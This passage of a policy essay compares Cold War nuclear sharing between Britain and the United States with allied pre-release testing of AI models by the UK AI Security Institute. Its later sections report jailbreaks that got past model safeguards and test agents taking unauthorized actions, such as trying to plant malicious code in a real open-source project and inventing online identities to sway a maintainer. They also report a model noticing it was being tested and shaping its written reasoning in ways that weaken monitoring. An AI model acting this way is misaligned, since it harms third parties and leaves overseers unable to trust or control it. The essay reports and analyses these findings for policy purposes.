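Macmillan was concerned about the agreement with Washington, but he also thought the report would severely shake public confidence in nuclear power at home. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the published account summarized the findings faithfully, so it was not a complete cover-up. But the government withheld the full text even from Sir Christopher Hinton, who had built the piles. He now headed the electricity industry and needed the safety information because the industry was building graphite reactors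 of its own.

Macmillan's choice suggests a general problem. Suppose a partner that reports an accident has a chance *d* of losing access to the shared technology. If it hides the accident, it has a chance *q* of being found out, and then it will certainly lose access. A partner that cares only about access will hide the accident whenever

*q* < *d*.

If reporting an accident carries a 20 percent risk and hiding it carries 5 percent, a member will hide it. These numbers are invented, but a coalition can encourage reporting in two ways. It can lower *d* by promising not to expel members over accidents that they report promptly. Similarly, American pilots who report an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. A coalition can also raise *q* by stationing its own inspectors at each site. Neither remedy would have reassured Macmillan, who had to persuade a foreign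 legislature that had made him no promises.

### A submarine reactor on Rickover's terms

The 1958 agreement that resumed nuclear sharing let the United States sell Britain one complete submarine reactor plant and provide information on its safety features and whatever Britain needed to design, make and operate it. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's reactor program, wanted a sale between companies, so the British engine maker Rolls-Royce bought the plant from the American firm Westinghouse. He also wanted Britain to manage afterward without continuing to ask his staff for help.

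The reactor went into HMS *Dreadnought*, Britain's first nuclear submarine, which entered service in April 1963. Rolls-Royce used what it had learned to build a British reactor for HMS *Valiant*, which followed in 1966. Rickover's terms gave the British a proven design and a strong reason to understand it. Australia will get much less under AUKUS, because its reactors will arrive sealed.

It's hard to say how much safety Britain gained, since nobody knows how well a first reactor of its own would have worked. An ally that copies a design also copies its weaknesses. A week before *Dreadnought* entered service, the American submarine *Thresher*, which had the same type of reactor, sank with 129 people aboard. Its reactor probably shut down during an emergency and left the crew without enough power to reach the surface. The US Navy then changed its procedures so that crews could restart a reactor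 faster. An ally needs to hear about such changes for as long as it uses the design, and a single sale does not guarantee that.

### British doubts about American explosives

Safety knowledge also flowed the other way. A nuclear warhead contains ordinary explosives that squeeze its core, and it is dangerous if a fall or fire can set them off. After 1958, scientists at Aldermaston, Britain's weapons laboratory, could study American designs in detail. Histories based on declassified British files describe their concern about PBX-9404, an American explosive that a hard knock could detonate too easily. For the Skybolt missile's warhead, the scientists planned to replace the American first stage with a British one that used a less sensitive explosive.

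This is good evidence that a second team can find a danger the first has accepted, but weaker evidence that sharing made American weapons safer. The United States later moved many of its own warheads to less sensitive explosives, but published accounts do not establish that British criticism was the reason. The two countries still run joint working groups on explosives and on responding to weapon accidents. Most of their discussions are secret, so outsiders cannot count the faults the groups have found.

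### Locks for the bombs at NATO bases

By 1960 the United States had stationed nuclear bombs at allied air bases in Europe. American law required Americans to keep custody of them, but some bombs were already loaded on allied aircraft that were ready for takeoff.

Late that year members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the bases with Harold Agnew, a physicist from Los Alamos. At one German base they found armed aircraft on the runway guarded by one young American soldier with a rifle. Agnew asked the soldier what he would do if a pilot tried to take off without permission, and the soldier had no instructions for that. The law gave the United States control of the bombs, but an allied pilot could probably have flown away with one.

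Agnew knew that Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, was working on a device that would keep a bomb from arming until someone entered a code. The committee took the problem to President Kennedy. In June 1962 he ordered such devices, called permissive action links, installed on American nuclear weapons in NATO Europe. An ally could then keep a bomb on its aircraft without being able to use it.

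Sharing led to a safety improvement here, but only because it had first created a danger. Bombs in American storage would not have needed protection from allied pilots. American legislators, rather than the allies, exposed the problem. They had the power to visit the bases and no stake in calling them safe. The locks eventually made other American weapons safer too, since the air force fitted similar devices to weapons under purely American control.

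Britain was slower to accept them, which shows that even the closest ally may turn down a safety technology it could have had. In the 1960s the Royal Navy rejected a proposal for coded locks on its missiles, partly because it thought they implied distrust of its officers. Britain's own air-dropped bombs had only a simple key, like a bicycle lock's, until it retired the last of them in 1998.

### Can rivals share safety technology?

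The United States has also considered giving safety technology to its rivals, because an accidental or unauthorized Soviet launch would harm Americans too. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the success of such transfers depends largely on how complex the technology is.

A country can share a simple idea through a speech or an article, but to share a complex technology it must also pass on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that engineers pick up by working together and can't easily write down. This requires close contact, in which the donor may reveal something about its weapons. The recipient also takes a risk, because foreign experts might learn where its weapons are weak or build in a hidden way to disable them. According to Ding, scientists who already trust one another can manage these risks better.

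| Recipient | What the United States did | How Ding's argument explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1960s | Described the locks in public | The basic idea was simple enough to pass on without close contact |
| China, 1990s | Declined to help with the locks | They had become more complex and closer to warhead design, and ties between the laboratories were still thin |
| Russia, 1990s | Helped secure and account for nuclear material | Scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories had built up trust |
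| Pakistan, 2000s | Gave equipment and training but not its own warhead locks | Simpler help was possible, but neither side trusted the other enough for more |

In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, John McNaughton, gave a speech about the new locks on American nuclear weapons, partly so that Moscow would hear of them. Evidently, even hostile countries can share this kind of safety information. However, the Soviet Union had its own reasons to keep weapons away from disobedient officers, so it might have developed locks without the speech.

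With only four cases, it is hard to separate the effect of trust between scientists from the effect of politics. Relations with Russia were unusually warm in the early 1990s, while Washington suspected China of stealing warhead designs. American lawyers also worried that helping Pakistan with its warheads would break the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ding's explanation is plausible, but politics could account for much of the pattern.

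Contacts between scientists can take a long time to build. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) traces American contacts with China to the political opening of the early 1970s, when the Chinese were newcomers and eager to learn. The two countries opened a nuclear security center outside Beijing in 2016. Competition between them has since derailed official work on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that still brings experts from both sides together at the center.

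Another objection is risk compensation. A government that trusts its locks might spread its weapons more widely or keep more of them ready to fire. NATO's experience lends this some support, because the locks made it easier for Washington to leave bombs at allied bases.

### Safety methods that also improve AI

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the history of the locks to AI. It warns that helping China make its AI safer might also make that AI more capable. It suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation and instead discuss subjects such as risk management and incident reporting.

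AI makes this problem worse because work that makes a system safer often makes it more capable too. A lock on a bomb does not make the explosion bigger, but training AI with feedback from human raters, which grew partly out of research on making AI do what people want, also made chatbots useful enough to sell. Methods for finding out why a model fails can also show developers how to improve it. Some kinds of safety help are much less risky to share than others.

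| Help with AI safety | How a partner could learn it | What else it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A warning that a model behaved dangerously | A short report | Little, if the report leaves out how the model works |
| Ways to protect model weights | Published standards, with advice for the strongest protection | Some of the donor's own defenses |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | The test and training in how to run it | Which abilities an attacker should look for |
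| Training methods that make a model more obedient | Close work with the engineers who use them | Algorithmic secrets that could improve any model |

Ding's argument suggests that the last kind is the hardest to give to a rival, because it is both complex and revealing. Allies can share it more easily because their engineers can work together for years and their governments have less reason to fear one another's progress. They still have to guard against leaks to rivals.

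RAND's preference for protocols over technical help is sensible between rivals, but among allies it would repeat the colonel's first idea at Oak Ridge, which was to give staff rules without explaining them. A Canadian hospital that runs an American model might receive a rule not to let the model change prescriptions. Staff who don't know the reason for the rule might still let the model edit the records that another program uses to fill prescriptions. To foresee that problem, they need to know how the model fails. They can learn this from an incident report that doesn't reveal how the model was trained.

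## Do allies hold each other back from risky decisions?

People who understand a danger can still fail to stop a decision they think is wrong. A coalition might be better at stopping such decisions than a single government, because more governments have to agree before it acts. But past allies gained little from a formal right to refuse. They held each other back mainly when one had something the other needed and was willing to withhold it.

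### What extra decision-makers change

Suppose four governments must all approve a training run, and each has an independent 30 percent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous one. The chance that all four get it wrong is 0.3<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.8 percent. As Belfield argues, partners would also demand evidence and make secret plans harder to carry out.

The benefit disappears if the partners don't really decide, or don't really judge for themselves. The next table uses the same invented 30 percent.

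| Arrangement | Chance of approving the dangerous run |
|---|---|
| One government decides | 30% |
| Four governments judge independently, and each has a veto | 0.8% |
| Four governments vote, but the strongest has a majority | 30% |
| Four vetoes, but all four rely on the same misleading test | Up to 30% |
| Four vetoes, but each government is 80% likely to approve | 41% |

In the last row, each government is less careful because it assumes the others have checked, or because it fears losing access to the model if it objects. Four careless governments with vetoes are then worse at stopping risky decisions than one government that knows it is responsible.

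Vetoes also block good decisions. If each of the four has a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a safe run, together they will block about a third of safe runs.

### When one ally restrains another

The historian Paul Schroeder argued in 1976 that European states between 1815 and 1945 often used alliances to manage their partners as well as to fight enemies. He thought every alliance was, to some degree, a pact of restraint.

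Jeremy Pressman's *Warring Friends* (2008) examined when allies succeed in restraining each other. A stronger ally could restrain a weaker one only if it used its power, and other priorities often kept it from doing so. American attempts to restrain Israel had mixed results. Israel stayed out of the 1991 Gulf War, but American pressure in the 1960s did not stop its nuclear program.

Gene Gerzhoy (2015) studied how the United States stopped West Germany from seeking nuclear weapons in the 1960s. He concluded that a protector can stop an ally from seeking them if the ally depends on it for defense and believes that the protector will withdraw its protection if the ally goes ahead, but maintain it if the ally doesn't.

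In most of these cases a strong state restrained a weaker one, but in a US-led AI project the other partners would have to restrain the strongest member. Pressman gives an example of this from April 1954, when the Eisenhower administration considered air strikes to save a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam. Congressional leaders wanted allies to take part, Britain refused, and the United States stayed out. Britain had no veto, but it could withhold the support that Congress had asked for. Eisenhower also had doubts, so it is hard to say how much Britain's refusal mattered.

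Jones (2011), in *Great Britain, the United States, and Consultation*, finds a similar pattern in the two countries' talks about the atomic bomb from 1950 to 1954. The Americans insisted on keeping the decision to themselves, but they knew they would need allies in a general war, so British views restrained them somewhat.

### Britain consents to the atomic bomb

In 1945, the United States needed British consent under the Quebec Agreement to use the atomic bomb against another country. This gave Britain a stronger right than any ally would have under Belfield's partnership.

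On April 30 Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson, Britain's military representative on the committee that ran the partnership, told London that the Americans would soon need its views. Hymans (2009), in *Britain and Hiroshima*, found only a minor discussion between Churchill and Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, about the proper form for giving consent, and no debate over whether to give it. According to Ruane, in *Winston Churchill, the atomic bomb and the end of the war*, other officials were uneasy that Washington had not consulted them, but Churchill preferred to trust the Americans. By June the Americans had chosen the first target on their own.

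On July 1 or 2, 1945, Churchill approved the American request to use atomic bombs against Japan. Wilson reported this to the committee at the Pentagon on July 4, and his report takes up three sentences in the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945). The British set no conditions about targets, timing or a warning. Their consent covered Hiroshima, Nagasaki and any further Japanese cities the Americans might choose.

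Churchill later wrote that there was never a moment's discussion about whether to use the bomb. Hymans points out that Churchill had ensured this himself by refusing to brief the cabinet or the chiefs of staff fully. He wrote "What can they do about it?" beside one of Anderson's requests to inform more people. In 1953 Lord Cherwell, his scientific adviser, told Churchill that Anderson had probably tried again in the spring of 1945 to bring the matter to the cabinet, with Cherwell's support. Cherwell could find no papers about it, according to the British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate*.

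Some of the few who did know had doubts. Lord Halifax, the ambassador in Washington, went to Secretary of War Henry Stimson on his own initiative to suggest giving Japan 48 hours' warning, but the Americans gave none.

Historians disagree about why Churchill consented so readily. Britain's official historians thought that the country was too weak to object and that Churchill hoped consenting would help it keep American cooperation after the war. Others think he wanted the bomb as a threat against the Soviet Union. Hymans argues that Churchill did not grasp the bomb's importance until he read the report on the first test, nearly three weeks after consenting.

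Churchill did want Washington to soften its demand for Japan's unconditional surrender, a change that might have ended the war sooner. He suggested this in February and again on July 18, but Roosevelt and then Truman turned him down. He could have made it a condition of British consent to using the atomic bomb, but he had already given that consent by July 18. Britain probably could not have stopped a determined American government, but Churchill never tried to use his veto to win concessions.

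### What Attlee obtained in 1950

Britain gave up its veto over American use of the atomic bomb in January 1948. On November 30, 1950, with Chinese troops advancing in Korea, Truman told reporters that the steps he might take there included "every weapon that we have." Prime Minister Clement Attlee arrived in Washington four days later.

American officials expected the British to ask to be consulted before any use of the bomb, and probably to ask for the right to consent to it. They advised Truman to make no commitment that restricted the United States. On December 7 Truman nevertheless told Attlee that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing. Truman said no, because writing down a man's word did not make it any better, according to Jessup (1950), in *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)*.

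Truman's advisers persuaded him to weaken the promise a day later, on December 8, by reminding him how angry senators had been about the old British veto. The joint statement, published by the Truman Library (1950), said only that it was the president's "desire" to keep the prime minister informed of developments that might lead to the bomb's use. American officials then asked the British to delete the spoken promise from their minutes. The British removed it from the copy they exchanged with Washington but kept it in their own.

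Truman never used the bomb in Korea, but this is weak evidence that Attlee restrained him. The White House had already said on November 30 that Truman had not authorized its use.

### Why Britain did better with its airfields

Britain had more success when it asked about American bombers based in Britain. In September 1951 Foreign Secretary Herbert Morrison pressed Secretary of State Dean Acheson for a general promise of consultation. The Truman Library's *US-UK Consultation on Atomic Warfare* (1951) records that Acheson saw no difficulty in consulting Britain before using its bases. But he said the president had to be able to answer "no" if anyone asked whether an agreement prohibited him from using the bomb.

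In January 1952 the British and American governments announced that using American bases in Britain in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision." They agreed on procedures in 1958. *No Annihilation Without Representation*, a history of how NATO planned to decide on nuclear use, cites a 1961 American summary, according to which the president and the prime minister were to speak personally before nuclear forces in Britain used American weapons.

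Attlee's request for influence over every American bomb had brought only a statement of goodwill, but when Britain asked about airfields that it could close, it got a share in the decision to use them. American officials drew the same distinction for other countries. The Foreign Relations of the United States' *Staff Study Prepared by Representatives of the Special Committee* (1952) advised the president to consider consulting other governments, especially those whose consent he needed to use their bases. If an ally refused, the United States could still attack from somewhere else.

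### Macmillan and the test ban

Harold Macmillan, British prime minister from 1957 to 1963, at first resisted a pause in nuclear testing because Britain had not finished developing its hydrogen bomb. He told Eisenhower that Britain could stop testing only if Congress let the United States share its weapon designs with Britain. He later became the most persistent advocate of a test ban among Western leaders.

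| Period | What Macmillan wanted | What the United States did | What else explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | American designs before any pause in testing | Changed its law in July 1958 and offered a pause in August | Experts had just reported that monitoring a ban was feasible |
| 1960 | A temporary halt to small underground tests, which were hard to detect | Eisenhower agreed in March | He was already leaning that way |
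| 1961–62 | New disarmament talks before American tests at Christmas Island, a British territory | Kennedy joined an appeal to Moscow, then began testing there in April 1962 | The Soviet Union had resumed testing |
| 1963 | A new approach to Moscow and a ban on all tests | Joined the approach and signed a treaty in August that still allowed underground tests | The Cuban missile crisis had alarmed both superpowers |

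Christmas Island is the best case for judging British leverage, because Kennedy wanted to use it for nuclear tests and Macmillan could refuse. Macmillan used this to get another round of diplomacy, but he did not prevent the tests. Refusing might only have moved them elsewhere, because the Americans also had Johnston Island. In 1963 Macmillan had less to withhold but may have had more influence, because Kennedy also wanted a test ban treaty. Allies can evidently help a leader who already leans toward restraint, even if they cannot force restraint on a reluctant one.

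The 1958 bargain is less encouraging, because Britain supported a pause in nuclear testing once it had secured American help that made further tests less necessary. An ally in a shared AI program might likewise oppose a halt to training until it had received its partner's latest model or the methods behind it.

Dependence on the United States later restrained Britain itself. From 1962 Britain tested its nuclear weapons underground in Nevada, so when the United States stopped testing in 1992, Britain had to stop as well.

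### Consultation, votes and vetoes

NATO's members argued about their say over nuclear weapons throughout the Cold War. According to *No Annihilation Without Representation*, the Americans rejected giving each of the fifteen members a veto because it could delay the response to a surprise attack. The Europeans had mixed feelings because a veto might stop the United States from acting rashly, but an American veto might also stop the United States from defending them.

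In 1963 the strategist Klaus Knorr proposed that all fifteen NATO members decide by consensus in peacetime and that five of them decide by majority in wartime. This was hardly realistic, since three countries without nuclear weapons could have outvoted the United States and Britain, which owned them. General Lauris Norstad, NATO's former commander, suggested deciding by majority vote but letting a dissenting country withhold any nuclear forces it had not already committed to the alliance. NATO adopted neither plan, though in 1962 the United States had promised to consult its allies before using nuclear weapons anywhere in the world, "if time permitted."

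Some allies were not sure they wanted a say in decisions to use nuclear weapons. In the mid-1950s, Danish officials worried that if the public knew Denmark could influence such a decision, people would press the government to oppose using the weapons. That pressure is one way adding governments might produce restraint, so the case for including a partner is weaker if it avoids responsibility for the decision.

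A right to consultation is the easiest of the three to obtain. It lets partners ask for evidence and object, but the leader can ignore them or tell them too late. A weighted vote binds the leader only if the leader cannot win alone, which can depend on small details of the voting rule, as we saw with Forethought's draft treaty. A veto is formally the strongest right, but it can block urgent or useful work, and the leader has more reason to evade it or abolish it, as the United States did in 1948.

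### Which AI decisions could partners influence?

The right that suits a partner depends on the decision, because some decisions leave more time to object and need more help from allies.

| Decision | What partners could withhold | Most promising right |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | Money, chips, electricity, staff | Veto or large majority |
| Using a model inside the project | Staff, if they know about the use | Limits agreed in advance, with partners' inspectors on site |
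| Releasing a model | Access to their markets | Large majority for customer access; veto for publishing weights |
| Using a model in war | Data centers and bases on their territory | Joint decision over their own sites; consultation elsewhere |

Developers plan large training runs well in advance, so partners would have time to demand evidence, and a delay would rarely cause an emergency. A veto is therefore more practical for training runs than it was for nuclear retaliation. Belfield mentions chips that would run a job only after every party had approved it, which would give each partner a veto that the leader could not simply ignore. But this would do little about the many small experiments that now drive much of AI progress.

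A project might use a new model internally, to write code or design its successor, months before any customer sees it. Partners could not vote on every task, and they might not know that the work had begun. Forethought's draft treaty requires a supermajority to decide when to "deploy" a model but does not define the word. A leader could claim that internal use doesn't count, much as American officials replaced "consult" with "inform" in 1950. The founders would have to settle this before the project had a useful model.

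A release happens on a particular date, and a partner can refuse to let the model into its market. That threatens a company that wants customers there, but it matters less if the project publishes the weights, because people can download them anywhere. The case for a veto is strongest when the project plans to publish the weights, since the partners cannot correct a mistake afterward.

No American president is likely to let allies veto a military use of AI, particularly during an attack. Allies that host data centers might still obtain something like Britain's arrangement for joint decisions on American use of its airfields. Forethought's plan to put half the computing power outside the United States would help them do so. But the United States can move a model to an American data center much faster than it can move a bomber squadron to another base, provided there is computing power to run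 the model.

### Does the right to leave restrain the leader?

Belfield thinks the US government would have to keep most partners more or less on board because they could withdraw. The threat of withdrawal can prevent a risky step only if the US would lose more from the partner's departure than it would gain from the step. The partner must also prefer leaving to accepting the step, or the US will not believe the threat.

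Allies have resources they could withhold from an American project. Forethought lists chips, chipmaking machines, their citizens' labor and access to their markets. Belfield adds money and cheap electricity. If the allies pooled these resources in a project of their own, they could slow the American one and perhaps compete with it.

However, most of these threats would take effect slowly. If the Netherlands stopped selling chipmaking machines, the United States would have trouble expanding its supply of chips, but the chips already in its data centers would keep running. Threatening to leave therefore gives an ally more influence over next year's project than over tomorrow's training run. Staff could leave sooner, though some might prefer to stay with the Americans.

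The leader can also make threats. Belfield concedes that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for defense against China, and doubts that they could replace its protection. Gerzhoy thinks the same kind of dependence made American pressure on West Germany work. An ally in that position is unlikely to leave over a single unsafe model, especially if it would also lose access to every later one.

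Forethought replies that allies' threats might not need to be very credible if the allies ask for little, since the United States would still control most of what happened. Such threats may get allies into the project, but they would not stop a model that Washington thought would decide its rivalry with China, because that is a much larger request.

Other threats could make AI more dangerous. Forethought's list includes selling chips to China and racing to build a rival AI. If a partner did either to protest a reckless decision, the United States might have another reason to hurry.

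The right to leave therefore gives partners some influence over the project's general terms, but little over individual decisions. They could improve their position by forming a group before negotiations, as Forethought suggests, so that Washington could not easily replace them one at a time. They could also tie a contribution to a particular decision, as Britain did with its airfields. A country that hosts a data center could agree to power a training run only after its own experts had seen the safety tests. It could then refuse one dangerous run without leaving the alliance.

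## What has allied testing of AI models achieved?

An ally that will supply power for a training run only after seeing safety test results needs experts who can judge the results, as Britain has at AISI. Testing models before release is the furthest allies have gone so far in sharing frontier AI, so AISI's record is the most direct evidence available of what a coalition might add, although AISI cannot stop a launch.

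### How AISI gets access

No British law requires companies to give AISI access to their models. AISI relies on promises that companies made in November 2023, when Britain hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Infosecurity Magazine reported that eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to give deeper access to future models before their public release. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended this voluntary system in the summer of 2026 but did not rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Weeks later, the White House reportedly asked two companies to keep new models from AISI (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026).

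Companies that cooperate give AISI a good deal of access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a relationship that began with consultations and grew into testing at several stages of development. The testers received internal security information, early safeguards and versions of models that customers never see, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, it could also read the model's raw reasoning.

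None of this requires a copy of the weights, but the details of a company's safeguards are also secret. There is no public sign that AISI has leaked anything, although some of the atomic spies went undetected for decades.

AISI gives the developer enough detail to fix a flaw but tells the public much less. It publishes some results in its own reports. Others appear in the developer's system card, a document describing a model's risks and tests, so the developer controls when the public reads them.

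### From one agreement to a network

In April 2024 Britain and the United States signed a memorandum on AI testing. AISI summarized it as a plan to test models jointly, share research and access to models, and exchange staff. The two countries also agreed to align their scientific methods, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *UK and US to partner on safety testing AI models*. By then AISI had tested one frontier model before its release. That month it also tested models already in public use and found that even basic jailbreaks, prompts that make a model ignore its rules, could defeat their safeguards.

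The first joint tests covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The two governments published the results in November and December 2024. In most cases, American testers could get past Sonnet's built-in safeguards with jailbreaks that were already public. Anthropic had released the model about four weeks before the report on it came out.

In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union also launched a network of national institutes. For their first joint exercise, members ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change a model's score. The exercise was useful groundwork for any coalition that wants common safety limits. But anyone could download Llama 3.1, so members didn't have to trust each other with secrets, as was also the case in the Kimi K3 assessment.

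The bilateral arrangement has gone further. Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to let both governments test their models before release, according to IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*.

### Safeguards that failed and were repaired

AISI's clearest achievement is finding ways around safeguards and reporting them to companies. Anthropic used findings from the British and American testers to change its defenses, and says that one attack led it to restructure its safeguards instead of patching a single flaw.

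AISI began testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025). The tests covered GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer for its user. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI redesigned whole parts of ChatGPT agent in response to outside testers, but several groups had tested it, so AISI deserves only part of the credit.

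GPT-5 is a less encouraging case. OpenAI reported in the model's August 2025 system card that AISI had found one jailbreak that got past every layer of protection. OpenAI was still patching it when the model came out. The company argued that anyone developing such an attack would have set off many alarms and lost their account. That may be true, but the case shows that a company can release a model before fixing a serious weakness that a tester has found.

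AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. For certain malicious requests, experts needed about 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the newer of two models released six months apart. This suggests safeguards can improve quickly, but AISI found that they vary a lot between models. Its figures don't show how much of the improvement came from government testing, since companies also hire private testers and have their own reasons to stop misuse.

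### A test that reached the real world

Testing can also create danger. Between July 25 and 28, 2026, AISI carried out 122 cyber test runs with agents based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave the agents internet access and turned off the companies' cyber safeguards to test the models' full capabilities. In ten runs, according to eWeek, agents took a total of 19 actions that AISI had not authorized, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to win over one of its maintainers. The attempt failed, and AISI found no resulting harm.

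OpenAI says that AISI told it about the problem on August 3, six days after the runs ended. AISI's reporting of its own accident is a good sign, given that Macmillan withheld the Windscale report to protect his cooperation with Washington. But six days is a long time when the accident involves software that can copy itself or attack third parties. Each government that tests dangerous models adds another place from which they might escape, so a coalition would need common rules for containing them.

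AISI then built a safer test of this kind of behavior, in which other models simulated the internet. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent). When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, so it might behave differently in a real network.

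AISI also studied whether people could still supervise Astra by reading its written reasoning. Without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve competition mathematics problems rated at about 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. When told to control how its reasoning looked, it complied 93 percent of the time, up from 48 percent. Monitoring that depends on written reasoning would therefore have less text to work with, and that text would be less reliable. AISI did not test whether Astra could evade such monitoring, and said that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

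### Breaking into the hardest network

In spring 2026, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, as *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports. An earlier version had managed 3 of 10. The newer version also solved a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

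AISI had planted a way into its earlier networks for models to find. It therefore spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with no planted route and defenses that followed many recommended practices. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The table shows the results reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

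| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which implies with 95 percent confidence that it would succeed at least 78 percent of the time under the same conditions. Those conditions favored the attacker. AISI tested the model with its cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not reflect public use, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

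The results supported OpenAI's own risk rating but did not change it. OpenAI calls a model's hacking ability "Critical" if, for example, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It confirmed the rating on September 3 in its *Safety overview* (2026), three months before AISI published the Zero Energy results. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating when it launched the model in November, soon after AISI tested a pre-release version.

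Outside confirmation is still useful, especially to governments that must decide how urgently to protect their own networks. But the tester and the company agreed, so this was a fairly easy test of their relationship. It would be a harder test if a company rated its model too low and an AISI said so publicly. Companies might be tempted to underrate their models to avoid extra obligations. A Critical rating, for example, requires OpenAI to add safeguards even when only its own staff are using the model.

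### Would American testers have found the same flaws?

American testers would probably have found some of them. CAISI tests models from many of the same companies. It also found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day, although the product was already public by then.

If the two governments recorded every flaw that each found separately, they could estimate how much a second team adds. Suppose that AISI finds *a* flaws, CAISI finds *b*, and *m* flaws appear on both lists. If they search independently and every flaw is equally easy to find, the total number is roughly

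*a* × *b* / *m*.

If AISI found 12 vulnerabilities and CAISI found 10, with 6 in common, the estimated total would be 20. CAISI alone would have found half of them. Together they would have found 16, leaving about four that an attacker could still find. These numbers are invented, and the governments have not published real ones. The estimate would be too low if both teams looked in the same obvious places.

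This is a drawback of aligning scientific methods, which the 2024 memorandum proposed, even though common methods make results easier to compare. A coalition would get more from its partners if they agreed on how to report results but designed some tests separately.

Two tests of GPT-6 Astra show how much the choice of test can matter. In its results in OpenAI's system card, the private American-Israeli firm Irregular reported no successful attack by Astra on a fully hardened target. But Astra succeeded in every completed run on AISI's hardened network. The targets were different, and AISI's setup error may explain part of the gap. Even so, a government that had read only Irregular's result might have underestimated the danger.

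The extra tester does not have to be an ally, however. The research group Apollo, four private red-teaming organizations and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio also tested Astra for OpenAI. A government mainly adds knowledge that private testers lack, such as what its intelligence agencies know about real attackers. The American government has that knowledge too, so Britain contributes a second judgment more than a unique skill.

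### Has a finding ever delayed a release?

There is good evidence that test findings have changed safeguards, but no public evidence that an AISI finding has delayed a launch. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the same day that it published AISI's concerns about monitoring. OpenAI's own tests had found the same decline. The company said it was confident enough to go ahead because Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety and security restrictions.

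Some launches may have been delayed without outsiders knowing. If AISI reported a flaw two weeks before a planned launch and the company quietly moved the date, neither would have much reason to announce it. But it is hard to rely on a safety rule when nobody can see it working. AISI's public record shows that safety norms have improved, with more demanding tests and some repairs, but it shows very little restraint.

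Short schedules also limit what testers can achieve. Apollo had three days with Astra and concluded that the model's low rates of bad behavior were not substantial evidence either way, partly because it often recognized that it was being tested. AISI tested the pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy for four days in November. Four days is enough to discover that a model can break into a network, but not how it behaves over months of work. Outside testers usually have to accept the time they are given, whereas a co-owner could insist on more before a release.

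### Does a guest soften its criticism?

AISI needs developers to invite it back, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism. It has still published results that must have been unwelcome to them, including a model's attempt to attack a real software project, and it openly states limitations such as its lack of time with Astra. However, a report that a model is exceptionally good at hacking may help to sell it. Criticism of a developer's safeguards, or of its decision to release a model, would be better evidence of AISI's independence.

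METR, an American nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, is a useful comparison because it also depends on companies for access. In early 2026 Anthropic gave it an unredacted report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). It reviewed two versions and expected Anthropic to update the public one to resemble the second (METR, 2026). In May, METR (2026) described a similar process for a report on AI that automates AI research.

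METR's review of Anthropic's next risk report, in October 2026, was much harsher. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." So an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill can still criticize it strongly.

This does not prove that AISI is more timid than METR, because they do different jobs. AISI mostly measures what a model can do, while METR was judging whether a company's argument was sound, which is more likely to produce a verdict. Outsiders can't compare AISI's private reports with its public ones, so they can't tell whether AISI leaves its harshest conclusions out of the public versions.

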